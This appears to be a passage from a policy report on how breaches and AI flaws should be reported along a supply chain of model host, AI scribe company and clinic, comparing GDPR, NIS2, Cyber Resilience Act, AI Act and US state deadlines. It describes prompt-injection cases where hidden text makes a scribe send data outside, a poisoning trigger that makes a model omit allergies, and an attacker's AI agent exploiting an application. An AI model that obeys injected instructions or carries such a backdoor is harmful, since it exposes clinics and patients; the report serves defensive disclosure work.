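The third gap concerns suppliers two or more links away. The inference host has no contract with the clinic and normally reports to the scribe company that hired it. If the scribe company is slow, has gone out of business or has an intruder reading its email, the warning may not reach the clinic. Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires a report to the component's maker but doesn't require the maker to warn everyone else who uses the component.

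A developer may have no contact with deployers that download its open weights. It can't notify deployers it doesn't know about, and Colorado's duty to tell "known" deployers would not have covered them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that disclosure centres could label reports by model and let organisations subscribe to the labels. Its example is Meta subscribing to reports about Llama 3.3, but a hospital that runs a copy of Llama could subscribe too. This would work only if the hospital had recorded which model it was running.

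### Why AI flaws fit ordinary disclosure badly

In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the supplier has an agreed time to fix it, and one of them then publishes the details. Many flaws also get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so companies can check whether they use the affected product.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adapting this process to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". They give seven differences, each of which affects what a useful notice would look like.

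| Difference | Consequence for a notice |
|---|---|
| Companies keep models and training data confidential | The recipient may be unable to reproduce the attack |
| Most weaknesses affect many models | "This model is open to prompt injection" is not news; the method that attackers are using may be |
| Each request to a model can be a separate attack | A slow, formal process for every incident would collapse |
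| Defences are immature | There may be no fix to wait for before publishing |
| The cause may lie in data, weights or code | The first notice often can't identify the company at fault |
| One model serves many purposes | A flaw can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another |
| AI attacks and ordinary attacks can have the same result | The notice should describe how the attacker got in, as well as what they took |

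As an example of the sixth difference, Bieringer and colleagues compare a vision system that confuses red and green in a self-driving car with one that does so at a supermarket checkout. A model developer can't judge how serious a flaw is for each customer. It should describe what the attack makes the model do, and let the scribe company decide what this means for patients' letters.

Bieringer and colleagues also propose remedies. Companies could collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, which the paper calls disclosure datasets. A company that can't reveal its model could demonstrate the same attack on a public one, using unrelated data. An AI bill of materials, which lists a system's data, models and software, would help others find out whether they use the same component. They also want an independent body to receive and verify reports and protect confidential details.

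"Doomed to fail" is too strong, since ordinary disclosure worked quite well for EchoLeak, for example. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe the opposing view that a command that leaks data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Ordinary disclosure suits a complete method of stealing data, because a company can block that method. It is much less suited to the model's general tendency to follow injected instructions. The batches that Bieringer and colleagues propose are a better way to share examples of that tendency.

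According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), several organisations classify AI weaknesses, but there is no widely accepted standard. The notice should describe the attack in ordinary words, with a catalogue number if one exists, because a deployer such as a clinic shouldn't have to learn a classification to understand a warning.

Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They describe 44% of the companies as "silent", meaning that these companies accept reports but don't address AI flaws. The silent companies were typically makers of generative AI applications, like the scribe company. Of the policies that did address AI flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and 27% included jailbreaking. A clinic should therefore ask before it signs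 whether its supplier accepts reports of prompt injection, and where to send them.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The clinic may not know the model's version, so the scribe company should display it in the product. Showing only the app's version will not help the developer much.

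Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and can send one machine-readable report to several developers and coordinators. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and those answers determine the remaining questions. Researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, but nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It does not yet cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning or a shared supplier, so companies in a supply chain still need to notify each other directly.

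### How delays add up

Suppose an intruder copies transcripts from the host. The host tells the scribe company, the scribe company tells the clinic, and the clinic tells the data protection authority. The clinic has 72 hours to report, and the other two must give their notice without undue delay.

| Time each company takes | Clinic hears after | Authority hears after |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours each | 6 days | 9 days |
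| Host and scribe company 24 hours each, clinic 72 | 2 days | 5 days |
| Host tells scribe company and clinic together within 24 hours, clinic takes 72 | 1 day | 4 days |

The periods add up because of how European guidance defines awareness. A controller becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the incident happens at a processor, the controller is in principle aware once the processor informs it. In the first row, the clinic's 72 hours therefore begin on the sixth day, and it can meet its own deadline by notifying the authority on the ninth.

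The real delay may be longer, since a company can investigate briefly before it counts as aware of a breach. If the host spends two days confirming that the intruder reached customers' data, the authority learns of the breach after 11 days in the first row and seven in the second. One respondent to the consultation on the guidance objected that the controller gets no such period when its processor reports a breach, and so has no time to check the processor's work. The objection is fair, but the controller can send the authority an incomplete report and correct it later.

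According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar test, under which a manufacturer is aware when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. If attackers exploit a flaw in a component, the maker of the finished product has to report it, but may depend on the component's maker to find out about it.

#### When a controller should have known earlier

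A controller can't always use its processor's delay as an excuse for reporting a breach late. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* summarises the regulator's 2020 decision about a bug that made some users' protected posts public. Twitter's Irish company was the controller and its American parent, Twitter Inc., was the processor.

- **26 December 2018:** An outside contractor received a report of the bug.
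- **29 December:** The contractor passed its assessment to Twitter Inc.
- **2 January 2019:** Twitter Inc. began its security review, after a delay that the company blamed on the holidays.
- **3 January:** Twitter Inc. judged that the bug might be a personal data breach.
- **4 January:** Staff opened an incident ticket but forgot to add the data protection officer.
- **7 January:** The Irish company learned of the breach.
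- **8 January:** It notified the regulator.

The Irish company argued that it had met the 72-hour limit because it had reported within a day of hearing about the breach. The regulator decided that the company should have known by 3 January at the latest, and did not accept the holidays as an excuse. It fined the company about €450,000 for reporting late and keeping poor records of the breach.

This limits how far a controller can let the periods add up, but the exact limit is unclear. The two companies belonged to one group, and the delay came from a failure to follow their own procedure. A clinic has far less influence over a host it has never dealt with. Still, a clinic that lets its supplier send breach notices to an unread mailbox would be in a weak position.

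Under the US health-data rule, the delay can be far longer. If a host, a scribe company and a clinic each took the maximum of 60 days to give notice, patients would be told after 180 days. The clinic's period can start earlier if the scribe company is legally its agent, and taking the full 60 days without a good reason would break the rule.

For patients, when the clinic hears of the breach usually matters more than when the authority does, because the clinic can cut the supplier off. Suppose the intruder also has a key to the clinic's records and uses it to read 60 of them a day. By the time the clinic hears, the intruder has read 360 records in the first row of the table, 120 in the second and 60 in the third. A law that shortened only the clinic's own deadline would not change these numbers.

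### Designing the duty

The following design could go into a contract now or into legislation later. It covers every company in the supply chain, whether or not it handles personal data.

#### Trigger

A company's duty to report should start when it reasonably suspects harm to another company's data, keys or models, as in the contract clause suggested earlier. It should not have to prove that an intruder took anything. An unexplained login to a machine that runs customers' models would qualify, but a failed attempt to guess a password would not.

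A serious vulnerability that nobody is known to have exploited needs a separate rule. If customers can protect themselves, for example by turning off web access, the supplier should tell them within seven days. If only the supplier can fix the vulnerability, it can wait to tell them until it has.

#### First notice and updates

A company that suspects a breach or flaw should send the first notice within 24 hours, even if the notice is incomplete. Each company that receives it should pass it on within another 24 hours, without finishing its own assessment first, because holding a notice back to improve it can turn a 24-hour delay into a 72-hour one.

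The sender should update recipients three days after the first notice, then weekly until the investigation ends, and immediately whenever recipients need to do something new. The last update should explain the cause. If the suspicion proves wrong, the sender should clearly withdraw the notice so that nobody downstream keeps acting on it.

Every notice needs a status of suspected, confirmed or ruled out. A confirmed personal data breach will normally start the clinic's 72-hour reporting deadline. If a breach is only suspected, the clinic has a short time to investigate, and it should use that time, given what happened to Twitter.

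#### Recipients

A supplier should notify every direct customer whose data, keys or models might be involved, and the maker of any component that the attacker exploited. Each recipient should then do the same.

The host is two links away from the clinics, so the scribe company can set up an address that automatically forwards the host's alerts to every clinic. The host does not need to know the clinics' names, and alerts still get through if the scribe company's staff are asleep. The address should accept messages only from senders it can verify, or an attacker could use it to send all the clinics a false alarm.

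For open-weight models, the developer should publish the notice on its permanent security page, send it to subscribers and ask the sites that distribute the model to display it. Some deployers still won't see it, so anyone who runs a downloaded model should have a matching duty to subscribe.

A clinic that reports a problem to the developer should include the time, the model version, the document the AI scribe read and what the scribe did. It should remove patients' details where possible. Often the developer needs only the text hidden in the document, which the clinic can put in a letter about an invented patient to show that the attack still works.

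#### Content

A notice should include at least the model version, the dates, the data and keys exposed, and the action the recipient needs to take. The table shows how a first notice to the scribe company and the next update might report an invented breach at the host.

| | First notice, Tuesday | Update, Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Suspected | Confirmed |
| Event | Someone used an employee's login on machines that run customers' models | The intruder read requests and copied a file of keys |
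| Model version | Your fine-tuned model, version 3.2 | Version 3.2; its files match the originals, so the intruder did not alter them |
| Dates | Since Sunday, perhaps earlier | Thursday 14:10 to Tuesday 09:30 |
| Data | The intruder may have read prompts and responses | 212 requests, with a list of their numbers |
| Keys | Treat all your keys as stolen | The file held two of your keys; no sign of use |
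| Action | Replace all keys today and keep your logs | Match the request numbers to clinics and patients |
| Next update | Friday at noon | The following Friday at noon |

The host's first notice contains very few facts, but with it the scribe company can replace its keys and save its logs on Tuesday instead of waiting for Friday's information.

A notice about a flaw in a model should also identify the affected setup, such as "version 3.2 with web access on". Otherwise, a deployer whose AI scribe has no web access might switch the scribe off unnecessarily.

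#### Confidentiality

Recipients need to share a notice with their own customers, advisers, insurers and authorities, so a confidentiality clause that forbids this defeats the purpose of the notice. The "amber" label in the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme security teams already use, suits most first notices because it lets recipients share information within their organisation and with clients who need it.

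The sender may withhold other customers' names and the technical details of an attack, but it should have to disclose that a particular customer's data may be at risk.

#### Protection for early notices

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting to authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability, and a voluntary report creates no new obligations for the company. European guidance on the GDPR likewise sets no penalty for reporting a suspected breach that turns out not to be one.

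Notices between companies need the same protection, which today depends on the contract. It should cover any notice that the sender reasonably believed when sending it, but not a notice that the sender knew to be false or misleading, or the failure that caused the breach. A clinic that suspends its scribe because of a warning should also be protected from having to pay for the days when it couldn't safely use the service.

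### False alarms

Some suspicions will be wrong, and a clinic that receives too many warnings may stop reading them, but a false alarm usually does little harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier sends ten early notices in a year and nine prove wrong. Each false alarm takes the clinic two hours, for a total of 18. If the tenth notice arrives after two days instead of six, the intruder in the earlier example reads 240 fewer records. The trade-off would be different for a clinic that had to stop all its letters at every alarm.

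A supplier that warns of a possible breach or flaw should match the action it requests to the strength of its evidence. It can justify asking clinics to replace a key on a weak suspicion, because that takes minutes, but it needs better evidence before it advises them to stop using an AI scribe.

Reports of attempted attacks on AI need stricter limits. Bieringer and colleagues warn that incidents could become far more frequent than in ordinary software, because an attacker can vary a prompt endlessly. A host can't send a notice for each attempt. It should send one when an attack succeeds or when a new method requires customers to act, and share the remaining examples with other developers in a monthly batch.

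Some suppliers will send vague warnings about everything to protect themselves. Requiring them to state a specific action in each notice, or to state that none is needed, makes that harder.

### Alerting attackers

A warning can help attackers by revealing a flaw to new ones or by showing an intruder that the company has noticed them.

The first danger justifies limiting technical detail, but it doesn't justify silence. A clinic can turn off email without knowing which sentence makes the scribe misuse it. Full details can go first to the companies able to repair the flaw, and later to others. With ordinary software, others normally get the details after the patch. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the companies should agree on a date instead. Ninety days would give them time to block the known route and test the result.

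Collecting notices in one place gives attackers another target. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes this point about the EU's reporting platform, which receives reports of exploited flaws, often before a patch exists. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a national cybersecurity team delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional circumstances, for as long as strictly necessary. The Act also limits access to reports of flaws with no fix to those who need to know. Companies should copy both precautions and keep reports of unfixed flaws out of ordinary ticketing systems that hundreds of staff can read.

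An intruder who is still inside may read the warning and delete evidence or copy data faster. The host should first save its logs and, if possible within the 24 hours, shut the intruder out. It should then phone the customer's security contact if the intruder might be able to read email. Police may occasionally ask for a delay to catch the intruder, and a short one can be reasonable if it is put in writing, has an end date and does not leave the intruder with working keys.

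Developers of open-weight models can't keep a warning from attackers, since anyone can read a public notice. But attackers can also download the model and look for the flaw themselves for as long as they like. Developers should publish the protective steps first and hold back a working example of the attack until deployers have had time to replace their copies.

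## Deciding what to report to authorities and affected people, and by when

A clinic that receives a breach notice from its supplier, or finds a breach itself, has to decide whether to report it to an authority and whether to tell its patients. Several laws may apply, each with its own trigger and deadline. Some incidents require five reports within four days, while others that are just as worrying require none. A company can work out its duties in four steps:

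1. **Establish what happened.** Record which systems the attacker reached, what the attacker read, copied or changed, and the evidence for each point. Keep confirmed facts apart from suspicions.
2. **Classify the incident.** Check whether it involved personal data, an exploited vulnerability in a product, a disrupted service, model weights or harm to people. More than one may apply.
3. **Find who must report.** This may not be the company that the attacker broke into. If an intruder copies transcripts from the scribe company, the clinic reports to the data protection authority, because the clinic is the controller.
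4. **Start the clock.** Count each deadline from the moment that company became aware, as the relevant law defines it. Staff should assume that nights and weekends count towards a deadline in hours.

The main European laws allow an incomplete first report, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse a missed deadline. A company that decides not to report should write down why. The GDPR requires controllers to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report, so that the authority can check the decision.

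### The reporting rules

The table covers five sets of European rules and three American state laws. Two of its main sources are the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible |
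| GDPR, Article 34 | Personal data breach that probably puts people at high risk | Controller | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| NIS2 | Significant incident, such as one that severely disrupts a service or could do so | Organisations under NIS2, such as most hospitals | National cybersecurity team or another national authority | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after that |
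| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notification of an incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
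| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Developer that signed the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
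| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Large frontier developer | The state's AI oversight office | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Large frontier developer | State authorities | Check the Act; do not assume California's 15 days |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer files each report once, through the online Single Reporting Platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the report goes to the national cybersecurity team in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. A manufacturer with no establishment in the EU normally reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its importer,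 then that of its distributor, and finally the country with the most users.

**AI Act, Article 73.** Under the Commission's draft, an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital, so an allergic reaction could qualify. But if a system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the manufacturer reports injuries under the medical device rules.

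The draft gives a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider of a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer has to file the report itself.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files, so even turning off a scribe's web access might require notice first, which could delay an urgent fix. The provider can usually avoid this delay by saving a copy of the model, settings and logs, sending a short initial report, and then making the change.

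California law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and loss of control of a model with the same result. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The final version of New York's law closely follows California's approach.

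### When the clock starts

Most of the European deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of the problem. The GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies and some other digital providers all treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the provider establishes sooner that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, it must report immediately.

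Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. If attackers irreversibly damage a power station on 1 March and the developer learns on 20 March that they used its model, the developer has two days from 20 March to report.

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law. A slow internal decision can therefore postpone the New York deadline, as it can with Microsoft's contractual notice period.

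Under any of these tests, the company should record when staff first suspected an incident, when they became reasonably certain, and what they did in between. If an authority later asks why the report came on the tenth day, this record will be the company's main evidence that it acted promptly.

### Four events

The next table applies the rules to four invented events, assuming that all the companies operate in the EU and that any frontier developer is also subject to the American laws. "Installed" means that the scribe is an app on the customer's computers, which brings it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

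| Event | GDPR | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act and Code of Practice | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen chat transcripts | Report to the authority and tell patients | Report if significant | Probably report if installed | Probably no report | No report |
| Exploited prompt injection, no personal data | No report | Report if significant | Report if installed | No report without serious harm | No report |
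| Stolen unreleased weights | Normally no report | Report if the developer is under NIS2 and the theft is significant | No report | Report within 5 days under the Code | No report unless someone dies or is injured |
| Poisoned training data found before harm | No report unless the attacker altered personal data | Report if significant | Possibly report if the product is already on sale | Possibly report under the Code if an attacker broke in | No report |

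#### Stolen chat transcripts

This event produces the most reports. Suppose that an intruder copies transcripts of a hospital's consultations from the scribe company, whose app is installed at the hospital. The company's own cloud software counts as part of the app. If the theft also counts as significant under NIS2, the deadlines could fall as follows:

| Time | What happens or is due |
|---|---|
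| Monday, 09:00 | The scribe company becomes reasonably certain of the theft |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The scribe company's early warning is due under the Cyber Resilience Act; it also informs the hospital |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The hospital's early warning is due under NIS2 |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The scribe company's notification is due under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Friday, 09:00 | The hospital's NIS2 notification and GDPR report are due |

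The two organisations therefore file five reports in four days and two final reports about a month later. They can save time by keeping one shared record of the facts, with times and numbers, and copying from it into each form. This also makes it less likely that two authorities receive different figures for the same theft.

The hospital must also tell the patients, because transcripts of medical consultations are so sensitive that their theft will usually put people at high risk. The GDPR requires the message to use clear and plain language, describe the breach and its likely consequences, explain what the hospital is doing about it, and give a contact. A useful letter would also give the date of the consultation and warn the patient about callers who seem to know what the doctor said.

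The hospital does not have to write to patients if the intruder took only encrypted files and could not obtain the key. If writing to each person would take disproportionate effort, the hospital can instead use a public announcement or something equally effective, though it would struggle to justify this if it still has patients' addresses.

In the United States, these duties come from health privacy and breach laws, because the three state AI laws do not cover a theft of this kind. A health care provider must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the provider must also notify the federal health department within the same period.

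#### An exploited prompt injection with no personal data

Suppose a supplier sends the clinic a price list containing hidden instructions. The scribe follows them and sends the clinic's confidential contract with another supplier to an outside address. No personal data leaves the clinic, so the GDPR requires no report, and the clinic is too small for NIS2 to apply.

If the scribe is an installed app, the scribe company must send an early warning within 24 hours, because an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product. If clinicians use the same scribe through a browser, nobody has to report the attack to any authority. It is hard to see a security reason for this difference, since the attack and the damage are identical.

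The scribe company can still report voluntarily. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, any person or organisation can use the platform for this, so the clinic could report the attack too.

The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The Act also counts measures that only mitigate a vulnerability, so the sensible reading is that the 14 days start when the scribe company blocks the route the attacker used, for example by preventing the scribe from contacting unknown addresses. Otherwise a company could delay the report for as long as it used a language model.

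#### Stolen unreleased weights

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model that its developer plans to release next month. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because the model is not yet on the market. Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply either, because the theft has harmed nobody and involves no high-risk system.

The Code of Practice is the clearest source of a duty to report the theft of model weights. It lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories report to the AI Office within five days. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay under Article 55 of the AI Act, but the Act does not list weight theft as one. The duty is also less certain if the developer never planned to offer the model in the EU.

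California requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A large developer could therefore publish its plan for protecting unreleased weights, have them stolen, and not have to tell the state. By the time somebody is hurt, the thief may have had the model for months. The law would work better if developers had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, because the authorities would need time to prepare.

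Other rules may require a developer to report the theft of model weights in some cases. The EU's NIS2 rules for cloud companies treat the theft of a company's trade secrets as a significant incident, so a developer that counts as a cloud company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If the weights contain memorised personal data, the theft could also be a personal data breach.

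#### Poisoned training data found before harm

Suppose the scribe company finds 250 planted documents among its fine-tuning examples. The planted documents train the model to leave allergies out of any letter that contains a certain phrase, but nobody has used the phrase yet.

If the company finds the documents before it releases the model, it probably has nothing to report. If the model is already in an installed app, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply, because a severe incident can include an event that could weaken a product's protection of important data or functions, even if it hasn't done so. The company should report then, since it would be hard to argue that a hidden command to omit allergies doesn't affect the product's integrity.

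The GDPR applies if the attacker created the poisoned examples by altering real patients' letters, since unauthorised alteration of personal data is a breach. It doesn't apply if the attacker only added invented letters.

Article 73 requires no report in either case, because the incident has not led to harm. The draft guidance notes that the OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that are only potentially harmful. The AI Act does not require anyone to report these, but learning about a near miss of this kind could be very useful to other companies, particularly if they took training examples from the same source.

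### Proposed changes to the GDPR deadline

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws that would lengthen the GDPR's reporting deadlines and require fewer reports. The EU is considering both changes but has adopted neither. The Council of the EU adopted a separate AI omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

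| | Current rule | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the authority | Any that may put people at risk | Only those likely to cause high risk | The same as the Commission in its June 2026 draft |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours in the June draft |
| Where to report | The data protection authority | One EU entry point for several laws | An entry point in each country |

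The Council of the EU's June text is its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states agreed their final negotiating position in October. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that this position includes national entry points and an EU information point. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 3 November, Diario Sabemos emphasised in *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) that no obligation had changed yet. Controllers should therefore keep to the 72-hour reporting deadline.

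The proposed threshold for notifying the authority would match the existing one for notifying individuals, as CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* explains. At present, the controller must report a breach that poses some risk, but not high risk, only to the authority. Under the proposal, the controller would only have to record it. The controller would still have to report the theft of consultation transcripts, but probably not the theft of a list of staff members' work email addresses.

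The case for the change is that authorities would spend less time on minor breaches and receive better reports of serious ones. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The main drawback is that authorities would see fewer small breaches. If 50 clinics each suffered a minor breach through the same scribe company, no clinic might have to report, and the authority could miss a pattern pointing to the supplier.

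The longer deadline matters less. In the earlier example of three companies that each took 72 hours, the authority would hear about the breach after ten days instead of nine. The clinic could use the extra day to check its supplier's account. The change would not delay the notice to patients, which has no fixed deadline.

A shared entry point would help with events like the theft of transcripts, where the hospital reports the same facts under two laws. But Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) records an objection from six countries, including Germany and France. They argued in a joint paper that a single EU entry point would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the laws require different information at different times. This is a good objection, because a hospital would still have to work out which rules applied before it filled in the form. According to Conventus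 Law, the Commission also proposed that a severe-incident report under the Cyber Resilience Act could satisfy NIS2 if it contained the necessary information. Unlike a shared entry point, this would reduce the number of reports.

The existing Single Reporting Platform accepts reports under the Cyber Resilience Act and is separate from the proposed entry point. Filing on the platform does not meet a clinic's duty under the GDPR.

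### The AI agent breach in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that an organisation had reported a breach of personal data in which the attacker used an AI agent. No organisation had sent the agency such a report before. The attacker controlled the agent, and the organisation that reported the breach was the victim. Headlines about a breach "by an AI agent" could wrongly suggest that a company had lost control of its own agent.

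AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes how the agent, which used a well-known language model, looked for vulnerabilities in generic files and then logged in. It then searched the application for flaws without further direction and found one that let it modify personal data and access invoices. The agency named neither the organisation nor the model. The details may change because they come from the organisation's notification, which the agency had not yet analysed.

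The victim's duty under the GDPR was the same as if a person had typed every command. The developer of the language model had no duty to report under the GDPR just because an attacker used its model. The AEPD pointed out that such use does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider's systems. If the flaw was in an installed product, its manufacturer could have a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act once it knew of the attack. Article 73 could apply only if the application was a high-risk AI system.

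If an organisation's own agent had caused the breach, for example by emailing a patient's letter to the wrong address, the organisation would again be the one to report it under the GDPR. It could tell the authority more than a victim of somebody else's agent could, because it would have the agent's logs, instructions and permissions, while the victim would see only the traces left in its own systems.

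The AEPD said that one notification does not establish a trend, but that AI-supported attacks are no longer only theoretical. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes the agency's advice, which affects reporting as well as prevention. The agency wants organisations to cover AI attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to review their response times, because an agent can test several systems at once. A security team that reads its alerts once a day may not become aware of an attack until long after the agent has finished.

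### Separate channels for AI or existing ones

Most governments receive reports about AI through channels they set up for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a developer of the most capable models. Four in five of the bodies that govern AI there had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly apply to organisations already covered by older rules, such as financial firms or operators of important services, and seldom to the company that built the model. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were legally binding.

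India already has a channel for reporting attacks on AI systems. Since 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report many types of incident, including these attacks, within six hours. The Spanish case also came through an existing channel, the ordinary GDPR notification.

The EU and California have reporting channels specifically for AI. The EU's AI Office receives reports about the most capable models, and Article 73 will create another channel for high-risk systems. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from both developers and the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor safety incidents and submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry, but not to report each incident.

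| | Existing channels | AI-specific channels |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses them | Many organisations, including small deployers | A few large developers, or providers of high-risk systems |
| What they capture well | Stolen data and disrupted services | Stolen weights, loss of control and harm that a model causes |
| What they tend to miss | The model, its version and the method of attack | Ordinary breaches, and attacks that cause no serious harm |

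Existing reporting channels are the better starting point for most incidents, because a clinic, for example, already knows its data protection authority and would gain little from a second form. Authorities could improve these channels by adding a few questions, such as whether the incident involved an AI system, which model and version it was, and whether the attacker used AI. The EDPB consulted on a common template for breach notifications in the summer of 2026, and that template would be a convenient place for the questions. Stolen model weights need a separate channel, because the theft may not affect any patient or customer and whoever receives the report needs to understand what the model can do.

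Both kinds of channel share some gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The second gap is a particular problem for prompt injection, which can cause a small loss to each of many deployers of the same product.

#### The voluntary US playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. CISA wrote it with other governments and AI companies after two exercises that simulated attacks. The playbook has checklists of what to send, such as how the company detected the incident and which AI systems it affected, and describes how CISA will analyse and pass on the information.

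A voluntary system can accept reports of incidents that the laws don't cover. The scribe company could report its poisoned training data, or an injection attack on its browser product, without first proving that the incident met a legal definition. But companies can also stay silent to protect their reputations, and those with the most embarrassing incidents have the strongest reason to.

The playbook also relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, then renewed it for a short period. A company should check that the protection is in force before relying on it. A company that shares information under the playbook must still make any report that another law requires.

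### Early reports of flaws that have no fix

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, usually before it has a fix. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that this would give government agencies a running list of software with unpatched flaws. An intruder or a dishonest official could steal the list, and governments could use it for surveillance. The experts proposed that manufacturers report only after a fix was available, and that the law forbid agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks.

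The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but let national cybersecurity teams delay the circulation of a report. The rules work in two stages:

- **In exceptional circumstances,** the team that first receives the report can delay forwarding it to other countries, but ENISA still receives it.
- **In particularly exceptional circumstances,** such as when circulation itself would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit.

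For a product on sale in all 27 EU countries, a normal report reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. The first kind of delay reduces these 28 recipients to two, and the second leaves only one with the full report. Both delays substantially reduce the number of places from which somebody could steal it. Neither resolves the experts' other concern, because the first team still receives the report and the delay rules don't restrict what a government may do with it.

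The risk also depends on what the report contains. The early warning can be very short, and the notification at 72 hours needs only a general description of the exploit. A scribe company could report that "hidden text in a PDF can make the app send data to an outside address" without including the text that worked. Someone who stole the report would learn which product to attack but would still have to develop the attack. An attacker also already knows about the flaw, so if the manufacturer didn't report it, the attacker would know about it and the authorities wouldn't.

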